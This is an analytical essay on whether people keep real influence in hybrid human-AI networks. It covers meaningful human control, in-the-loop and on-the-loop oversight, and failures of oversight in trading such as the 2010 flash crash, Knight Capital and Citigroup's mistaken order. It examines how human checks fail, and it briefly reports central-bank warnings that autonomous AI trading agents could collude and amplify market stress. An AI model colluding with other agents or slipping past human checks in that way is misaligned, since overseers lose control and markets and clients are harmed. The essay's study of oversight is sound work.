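# Whether humans keep real influence inside hybrid human-AI networks

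## The claim that networks keep humans in the loop, and what influence means

A hybrid human-AI network is a group of people and AI systems whose joint outcome depends on how they act on one another. Examples include a stock exchange where people and programs trade, a social media company's moderation operation where software and paid reviewers share the work, and a programmer directing a dozen coding agents. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, point out that such a network has different kinds of links as well as different kinds of members. Messages between AI systems travel fast and lose almost no information, while a message to a person has to wait for that person's attention. The AI systems in a network can therefore be much more tightly connected than a diagram of its links suggests.

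Some writers think hybrid human-AI networks are a safer route to very capable intelligence than a single AI, because people remain inside them. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "inside" means.

### Collective superintelligence

The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a shared and constantly updated store of human knowledge. In the 1980s the writer Peter Russell popularised the phrase "global brain" for humanity joined by telecommunications. Later authors, including the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, applied the idea to the internet, comparing each person or computer on it to a neuron.

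The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern term "collective superintelligence" its usual definition in *Superintelligence* (2014): a system of many "smaller intellects" that, as a whole, far outperforms every current cognitive system over a wide range of very general tasks. That is a high bar, since existing companies, governments and scientific fields all count as current cognitive systems. The definition does not require the smaller intellects to be human.

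There is also no obvious engineering reason why they should stay human. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, contrasts the collective form with "speed" superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster. A collective can only work on tasks that split into parallel parts, and it has more communication overhead. The notes conclude that a comparable fast system could do anything a collective can do, at least as well. They consider one possible exception, the diversity of knowledge in a group, but discount it because a single fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. If that is right, people stay in the collective only as long as someone chooses to keep them there.

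In an essay for Big Think, Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the company Unanimous AI, describes a collective superintelligence that would reach superhuman performance "while keeping humans in the loop" and would take in people's "values, morals, sensibilities, and interests" along with their knowledge. He sets a lower bar for performance than Bostrom does, requiring the group to outperform each of its members, human and AI.

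*Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the method behind the claim, called Conversational Swarm Intelligence. Software divides a large group into subgroups of about four to seven people, small enough for everyone to get a turn to speak. Each subgroup also contains a "surrogate", a language-model agent that follows the discussion, summarises the main points and passes them to surrogates in other subgroups, which raise them there in ordinary conversation. Surrogates add no outside information, but a hybrid version also includes "contributor" agents, which bring in outside facts and arguments that the subgroup has not yet discussed. Rosenberg argues that a contributor's point, like a person's, spreads only if it persuades one subgroup after another, and that the design therefore "maintains human control over the deliberative process".

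This argument has a gap, because software decides much of what people are given to judge. According to the Big Think essay, the system picks the insights most likely to challenge the members of each subgroup, and according to the chapter, surrogates adjust their wording and emphasis to convey how strongly the original speakers felt. Hemmatian and colleagues treat an AI that governs a network's links as a structure of its own, and argue that it can shift the whole group's behaviour more than any single member could. Rosenberg also regards the matter as open, and the chapter lists keeping human stakeholders in control of the deliberation among the tasks for future work. The results it reports mostly concern accuracy, such as higher group scores on IQ questions, or the participants' own impressions. In a brainstorming study with groups of 75, for instance, most participants said they felt more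 heard than in a single large chat room, but this does not show that they changed the result.

Rosenberg wants the hybrid partly as a defense against managers handing important decisions to AI agents. He expects them to do so once the agents appear to out-think the staff, even for decisions that call for human values as much as analysis. Scaling up human deliberation is meant to give managers an alternative.

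In *Superminds* (2018), Thomas W. Malone, a professor of management at MIT, observes that groups of people do most things now and recommends "putting computers in the group" where that helps. Many people, he writes, instead assume that computers will eventually do most things by themselves, with people in the loop wherever they are still needed. In the groups Malone describes, humans supply general intelligence and any special skills the machines lack, while machines supply knowledge and other capabilities that people lack. He adds that members may not know or care whether they are dealing with a person or a program.

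Malone's proposal is about making groups smarter, and it barely covers safety. But it does change the default by starting with the human group and adding a machine only if its inclusion is justified. The human share depends on how people's abilities compared with those of machines in 2018, so the argument for including people weakens wherever machines catch up.

### Membership and steering

"Keeping humans in the loop" can mean that people remain members of the network, which is a weak claim, or that they still steer it, which is a strong one.

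A network can easily satisfy the weak claim while failing the strong one. A purchasing department, for example, might have fifty AI agents negotiate contracts and send one clerk a summary of each deal an hour after signature. The clerk is a member of the network, but the company has already signed each contract before the clerk can object to it. An argument that networks are safe because they contain human values needs the strong claim, since those values can't protect anyone unless they affect outcomes.

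Under a counterfactual test of the strong claim, a person has real influence over an outcome if judging differently would have changed it in the direction the person intended. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to affect a system, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or giving input that a workplace ignores by default. These fail the test because a different choice would not change the outcome. An operator who halts a trading program in alarm, and so locks in the loss that the halt was supposed to prevent, also fails because the outcome did not change in the direction the operator intended.

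For a group, the test should be whether the network would have reached a correspondingly different answer if most participants had held different values. In a deliberation among 240 people, probably no single participant could have changed the result, yet the participants together may have decided it completely. An accuracy score cannot settle whether they did. When a group works on a puzzle with one right answer, everyone wants the same thing, so the group can perform well whether the people, the software, or both are steering.

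### Four kinds of influence

People can pass the counterfactual test at different points in a system's operation, and it helps to have names for these.

Decision-level influence is influence over a single case, such as a trade, a post or a command that a coding agent is about to run. Supervisory influence comes from watching a running system and interrupting or correcting it. Rule-setting influence covers the goals, limits and rules set for a system before it acts. Participation-based influence belongs to people whose labour, money or consent the system needs.

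The notes in *Superintelligence 5* give an example of how different decision-level and rule-setting influence can be. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster or more cleverly than any other individual would. The company applied its intelligence earlier, over months or years, when people there set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee by the door. The employee has decision-level influence over one packet of gum, while whoever wrote the procedures has rule-setting influence over thousands of such incidents without being present at any of them.

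Participation-based influence differs from the other kinds because it is mostly a power to refuse. Workers who can stop a system by walking out don't choose what it does day to day, though the people who run it have a reason to listen to them. It is also the kind of influence that disappears as machines improve, without anyone deciding to remove it, which is the central worry in writing on "gradual disempowerment".

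### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human role by its relation to a loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied these three categories to robotic weapons. The European Commission's ethics guidelines (2019) list a "human-in-command" approach alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. In this approach, people oversee a system's activity as a whole and decide whether and when to use it, which is close to rule-setting influence.

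If the person isn't paying attention, a system with a human "in" the loop waits for approval, while one with a human "on" the loop carries on unsupervised. Hemmatian and colleagues make a related distinction between a human gatekeeper, who controls what passes into and out of a cluster of AI agents, and a human supervisor, who checks what the cluster produces. Gatekeeping limits how much the network gets done, and supervision limits how far its errors spread. They conjecture that a system does badly when the person's role does not fit the main way the system fails.

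Military usage shows why "on the loop" has become more common. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the vocabulary to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators that the armed forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

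DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, wants the department to drop the vocabulary of the loop, objecting that whether a person is in the loop depends on where the analyst draws it. If the process is driving the car, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop, because the driver sets the control, steers and can switch it off. If the process is keeping speed and distance, the driver is only on the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the term sets no minimum quality for human involvement, so any involvement counts. A further objection is that it draws attention away from people upstream, such as designers, and encourages policymakers to insert a person somewhere and consider the matter settled.

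The missing threshold seems the most damaging of these complaints, and Human Rights Watch had faced the same problem fourteen years earlier. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. In a footnote, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and proponent of autonomous weapons, who accepted that oversight would not work if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. Rubber-stamping here means approving machine decisions as a formality, without a check that could change them. The labels describe a person's position in a process, so they don't distinguish an approver who rubber-stamps from one who checks carefully.

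### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to supply the missing standard. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 and others used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical foundation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone whose task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on controls very little. They then set out two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

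The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if the reasons or facts were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One example of a system that fails the condition is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake until somebody noticed that it was tracking the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

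The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for using it, while commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case because no one person meets both requirements.

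Two consequences matter for hybrid networks. First, the person whose reasons the system tracks may be a designer or a legislator rather than the operator, so people can keep control over a system that no one is watching when it acts. This is the rule-setting influence described above. Second, control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful human control over it.

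Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, identifies a problem with tracking, which seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one action, when often they do not. Two job applicants may each be better in ways that no common scale can compare. A hiring system that picks one of them does not go against anybody's reasons, but those reasons do not determine the choice either. The counterfactual test avoids some of this trouble because it depends only on whether a different human judgement would have led to a different outcome. However, it does not specify who should judge, or on whose behalf.

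### Counting corrected errors

For decision-level and supervisory influence, the test can become a number. When a machine makes mistakes and people review its work, one can ask what share of the mistakes the people put right:

share of machine errors corrected = coverage × detection rate × share of objections that take effect

Coverage is the share of machine decisions that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The last factor is needed because a person or software may overrule or ignore an objection.

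Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers check a random 10% of the decisions, which includes about 100 of the wrong ones. They detect 50% of these, or about 50 errors, and 80% of their objections take effect. This corrects about 40 of the 1,000 errors, or 10% × 50% × 80% = 4%.

This is simple bookkeeping and not a published result. It is useful mainly because the factors multiply, so that the product can never exceed the smallest of them. Perfect reviewers in the invented system would raise the figure only to 8%, while reviewing every decision, with the other two rates unchanged, would raise it to 40%. (In practice the rates would probably not stay unchanged, since people who review ten times as much tend to look less closely.)

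The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers choose cases at random. If they choose cases that are likely to be wrong, the share of errors they correct depends on how many of the wrong decisions they see. Reviewers who see 10% of all decisions but 60% of the wrong ones would correct 24% of the errors if they fix 40% of those they see.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate outputs. In the example, reviewers also see about 900 correct decisions. If they wrongly object to 5% of those, and 80% of the objections take effect as before, they introduce 36 new errors, which reduces the net gain from 40 corrections to four.

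The formula's largest omission is influence through rules. Suppose somebody changes the system's instructions and the number of wrong decisions falls from 1,000 to 500. The formula counts no correction because no reviewer changed a decision, yet this one change did more than twelve times as much good as all the reviewing. A low score is therefore evidence that case-by-case review is weak, but not that people have lost control of the system.

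To do better, a reviewer needs enough time, enough understanding, independent judgement, and the authority to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list by asking when oversight reduces risk. Their overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions, such as a wish to prevent the harm. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and points out that a threat from another person can take away an overseer's self-control.

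That list does not include time as a separate item, but it should for networks whose machine members are much faster than people. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) argues that merely requiring an operator to be "in the kill chain" is too lax, partly because the operator may have too little time or knowledge, or may be biased by the machine's presentation. Too little time mostly lowers coverage, though it also makes checks hasty. Poor understanding lowers detection, as does a lack of independent judgement, which can come from deference to the machine, pressure from an employer, or boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

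Authority determines whether an overseer's objection takes effect, and how much authority the overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot working beside a person might need a stop button or manual controls. Sterz and colleagues think that for software that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

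## Markets that move faster than people can react

Stock and futures exchanges have been hybrid networks of people and machines for decades, and regulators have reconstructed some of their failures second by second. This makes exchanges a good place to study what happens to human influence when people have too little time to use it.

### From the trading desk to the exchange

Selling a large number of shares at once pushes down their price, so traders usually hand a large order to a program that divides it into small ones and sends them out over minutes or hours. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described one such route in detail when it fined the London arm of the bank Citigroup. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), an order went through these stages:

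1. A trader enters the order in an order management system, stating what to sell and how much.
2. The system compares the order with preset limits. A "soft block" produces a warning, which the trader can override. A "hard block" stops the order, and the trader cannot override it.
3. The trader picks an execution strategy and confirms the order. One common strategy, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sizes its trades according to how much trading is normal at each time of day.
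4. An algorithmic trading system cuts this "parent" order into "child" orders, and a router sends them to the exchanges. The system can suspend an order by itself, for instance if the price has moved too far since the order arrived.

Until the order is confirmed, a person is in the loop and can cancel it at no cost. While the order executes, the trader and any monitoring staff are on the loop and can cancel whatever remains, but completed trades stand. Afterwards, the firm can only reverse its position by trading at whatever price the market offers, unless an exchange agrees to cancel trades at obviously wrong prices. By design, no person approves the child orders at any stage.

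### Crashes shorter than a reaction time

Some price movements begin and end before anyone can respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched millisecond price records from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes in individual stocks. To count as a crash, a stock's price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up, and fall more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Spikes had to meet the same criteria in the upward direction. They found 18,520 of these events, roughly a dozen per trading day.

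One of the crashes in the data lasted 25 milliseconds. According to the paper, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people take about a second to notice a cue and physically react to it.

Johnson and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that short events are different in kind. The sizes of events longer than a second fit a power law, a common pattern in market prices in which moves become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. The pattern breaks down for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpret this as a change from a mixed phase, in which people have time to assess information and act, to an "all-machine phase" in which programs alone set prices.

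They support the interpretation with a model. N traders, human or machine, watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) different strategies. What matters is the ratio of strategies to traders:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If η is above 1, few traders share a strategy, and price fluctuations are about √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1)) in size. If η is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies and move together, so fluctuations grow in proportion to N instead of √N. Their lower bound is about N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)) when each trader has two strategies. For 1,000 traders, m = 10 gives 2,048 strategies and a typical fluctuation of about 23 units, while m = 3 gives only 16 strategies and a typical fluctuation of at least 144. Johnson and colleagues place very fast trading in the crowded regime because a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can't use much history.

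However, the price records don't show who traded. The claim that machines alone produced the short events is an inference from the events' duration and from the model. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require data on the identity of trades.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, offer a simpler explanation for many of the events, which is a single large order. Using almost the same definition, extended to two seconds, they found 5,529 events in S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008. They checked whether the price moved in many small steps, which would suggest programs reacting to one another, or in one big jump, which a single order could cause. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one market order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one order was enough to meet the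 0.8% threshold. They conclude that a single order accounts for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events, and that a human trader could have caused many of them.

Large orders do this most easily where few other orders are waiting. Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple's heavily traded shares had nine.

Braun and colleagues' evidence is limited by their timestamps, which were accurate only to a second, so they had to space the trades within each second evenly. The average event also moved the price by roughly 1.4% to 1.5%, so "largest part" slightly overstates the effect of orders that moved it by little more than 0.5%, about a third of that average.

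Still, they have weakened the case for an all-machine market. Their result suggests that people had more influence before the crash, because a person may well have sent the large order and could have decided to split it up. But a crash of under two seconds is over too quickly for people to respond, whatever started it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the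 report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m., with markets already falling on fears about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time it used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

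High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they started selling them, and the price fell about 3%. The rising volume made the mutual fund's algorithm sell faster. At 2:45:13 the high-frequency programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price dropped another 1.7%.

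At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, attributed the recovery to the pause, saying it let participants enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staff also concluded that such a pause can be effective. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that the mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, after prices had begun to recover, so the recovery did not happen because the original seller had stopped. A person can react to a signal in five seconds but can hardly reassess a market, so programs probably placed much of the new buying. People at the exchange had made their contribution well before that afternoon, when they decided to build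 the safeguard.

In individual stocks, people had more time to react, but the first results were worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. The systems paused at about 2:45. Staff wondered whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand but could cover only some of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

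Each withdrawal was a reasonable human decision, but together they removed most of the buyers for some stocks. Some orders could then be filled only at placeholder quotes, and shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. By about 3:00, people had checked their data and returned to the market, and most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

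### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure of Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 took place inside one firm, rather than across a whole market like the flash crash. Knight's managers had the authority to stop the machine and strong reasons to do so. The firm was a US broker that accounted for around 10% of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble began when a technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to market. Nobody checked the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

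The new software reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg began sending child orders. It should have stopped once it had filled the parent order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and nobody had retested Power Peg since. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

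People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't show limits, so staff had to know them, and its figures lagged when volume was high.

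The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. This intervention changed the outcome, but it made the problem worse, so it fails the test of real influence. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

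### Citigroup's $444 billion order

At Citigroup, the original mistake was human. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for preparing the order was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order management system and typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

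The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed that was down. The system used −1 as the unit price instead, so the field showed −58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also fined Citigroup, and its *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest soft ones. One soft block covered this kind of mistake, since it applied to any basket of shares worth more than $100 million. But it too needed the missing price, and its message, at the bottom of the list, said only that the total could not be found.

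The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list of warnings. People who see many such prompts tend to approve them out of habit. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Preset limits stopped about $418 billion of the mistaken order, or 94%. Hard blocks removed $248 billion before the second pop-up appeared. Citigroup's algorithmic trading system then rejected another $7 billion and, once selling had begun, suspended orders worth $163 billion. That left 42 orders worth $24.6 billion that only a person could stop.

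Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the orders. The desk responsible for the bank's internal orders was on leave, and another desk had started covering for it eight minutes before the error. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which the covering desk did not escalate. When European share prices fell, its staff called other desks and searched the news for an explanation, without realising that the orders in their own monitoring system might be the cause. The second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so it saw only about 3% of them. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

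By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected the desk to own about $1.1 billion of shares, but the report showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes.

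### Rate times delay

The Knight and Citigroup cases fit a simple calculation:

damage ≈ rate of harm × delay before someone stops it

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from first trade to stop | about 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Loss | $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Unwanted trading per minute | about 89,000 trades | about $101 million of sales |

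These are averages, and the true rates varied. Knight's staff raised the firm's rate by mistake, and the final loss also depends on what it costs to reverse the trades. But at the average rate, somebody would have had to stop the router within about six seconds to keep Knight's loss below $1 million.

The two firms lost time in different ways. Knight's senior staff noticed a problem at the opening and spent most of the 45 minutes failing to find its source. At Citigroup, more than ten minutes passed before the trader noticed anything, and finding and cancelling the order took about three and a half more. At the average rate, the bank sold some $350 million of shares in that final stage. If the trader had waited for the monitoring team's email at 09:31, total sales would have been about $3.5 billion.

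The trader at Citigroup had partly set the rate in advance by selecting a strategy that spread the order over the rest of the day. A faster strategy would have left much less to cancel at 09:10.

### Limits, halts and kill switches

Faster reactions would have helped in both cases, but people can only react so quickly. They can instead decide beforehand when trading should stop.

A hard limit caps the damage however long people take to react. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of some $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit on its account had been able to stop orders, it would have done so within about a second. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the Citigroup incident entirely. The bank's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but London didn't have one until 13 May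 2022, eleven days after the error, when the bank set it at $4 billion.

A trading halt temporarily stops all trading in a market. After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any covered stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. People build it in advance, but unless it triggers automatically, someone still has to decide to use it during the emergency. A manual switch therefore shortens only the time between that decision and the shutdown. A switch alone might not have saved Knight, whose staff knew early on that something was wrong and kept looking for the cause. They also needed a rule requiring them to disconnect before investigating.

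Limits and halts of this kind are rule-setting influence, and in the Citigroup case they pass the counterfactual test. If managers in London had decided in 2013 that their desk needed the New York limit, the 2022 order would never have reached an exchange, as they would have intended. The preset limits that did exist also stopped far more of the order than any person did. Johnson and colleagues reach a similar position from theory. They write that because markets have no real-time controller, reducing the danger depends on choosing the trading rules carefully.

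This influence is narrower than it may look. People set a limit by judging which cases are extreme, and it has no effect on anything below it. Citigroup's new $4 billion block would let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the bank actually sold that morning, unless another control caught it. The influence also belongs to whoever sets the limit, usually a risk manager, an exchange or a regulator, and seldom the trader.

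### When preset rules fail

Several rules in these cases failed because nobody maintained them. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders. The PRA also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval. People who influence markets by setting rules don't need to react quickly, but they do need to keep reviewing those rules when nothing has gone wrong.

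Other rules measured the wrong thing. The mutual fund's algorithm in 2010 followed volume and ignored price. Knight capped the prices of its orders but did not compare the orders leaving its router with those going in. That comparison would have exposed millions of child orders coming from 212 parent orders. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because they applied only to larger falls.

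A rule can also work as designed and still cause trouble because of how people respond to it. In May 2018 Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at a European exchange's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and submitted the first part before the close. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

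The firms' automatic pauses during the flash crash had a related weakness, because each was set to protect its owner without considering the others. A pause may also be the wrong length. An advisory committee to US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds can interrupt programs that are reacting to one another, but it gives people little time to work out what an unexpected event means for prices.

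### AI trading agents

Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithms followed fixed instructions, though nobody foresaw the results. Central banks are now examining AI agents that choose more of their own tactics. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank also sees several risks to financial stability in the speed of AI progress, according to Central Banking's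 *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

Agents that respond alike would produce the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, whether or not that model explains the crashes of 2006 to 2011. Existing safeguards would cover only part of the problem. A hard block on order size works equally well on orders from people, simple programs and AI agents, but it does little against collusion or crowding, where each order may be of ordinary size. Market-wide halts can interrupt crowding, but only after prices have moved a long way.

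Some regulators doubt that a person in the loop is the answer. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The Citigroup case supports their doubts, since the person in the loop approved the order twice. But accountability is also slow. The PRA had raised concerns about Citigroup's controls from 2018, four years before the error, and the two regulators' fines, about £62 million in total, came two years after it. Accountability gives a firm a reason to maintain its limits, but the limits themselves still have to stop an erroneous order.

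Singapore's financial regulator has left firms some room to decide how much control they need. Its October 2026 guidelines let firms vary their approach in proportion to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, though the risk they describe is real enough.

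Regulators have begun to use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026). This could let them cover far more activity than their staff could review. It also makes the staff dependent on what the software shows them, much as Citigroup's monitoring team depended on a filter that removed 226 of 234 alerts.

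## What people can understand of the machine work they approve

Knight Capital's staff had the authority to stop their router, but they did not understand what it was doing, and their attempt to fix it made the problem worse. People who approve or correct machine work may need to understand whether an output is right, why the machine produced it, and how a large group of interacting systems behaves. They can know any of these without knowing the others.

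### Correctness, reasons and joint behaviour

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated work on 372 open problems in mathematics. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A computer had checked this proof step by step, so people could be confident it was right. But the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

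A person who has checked a proof may not know why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

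Neither kind of knowledge explains why a model produced one proof and not another. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a reviewer can judge a proof without knowing where it came from. But when an output has no proof, the reasons the model produced it may be most of the evidence a reviewer has.

People can understand an AI's reasons without knowing whether its answer is right. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acting as lenders received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not White. Participants who saw this knew an important reason for a borrower's rating, but they still did not know whether that borrower would repay.

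Understanding how programs behave together is different from understanding what any one of them does. Before the flash crash of 2010, a trading firm could understand its own automatic pause without foreseeing what would happen when many firms paused at once. Conversely, a regulator may correctly expect programs with similar strategies to make prices swing more, without knowing whether a particular order is a mistake or why a program sent it.

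### When checking is easier than producing

Having people review the work of a machine that is better at the task than they are makes sense only if checking the work takes less ability, or less effort, than producing it. Computer scientists have measured this difference for some problems.

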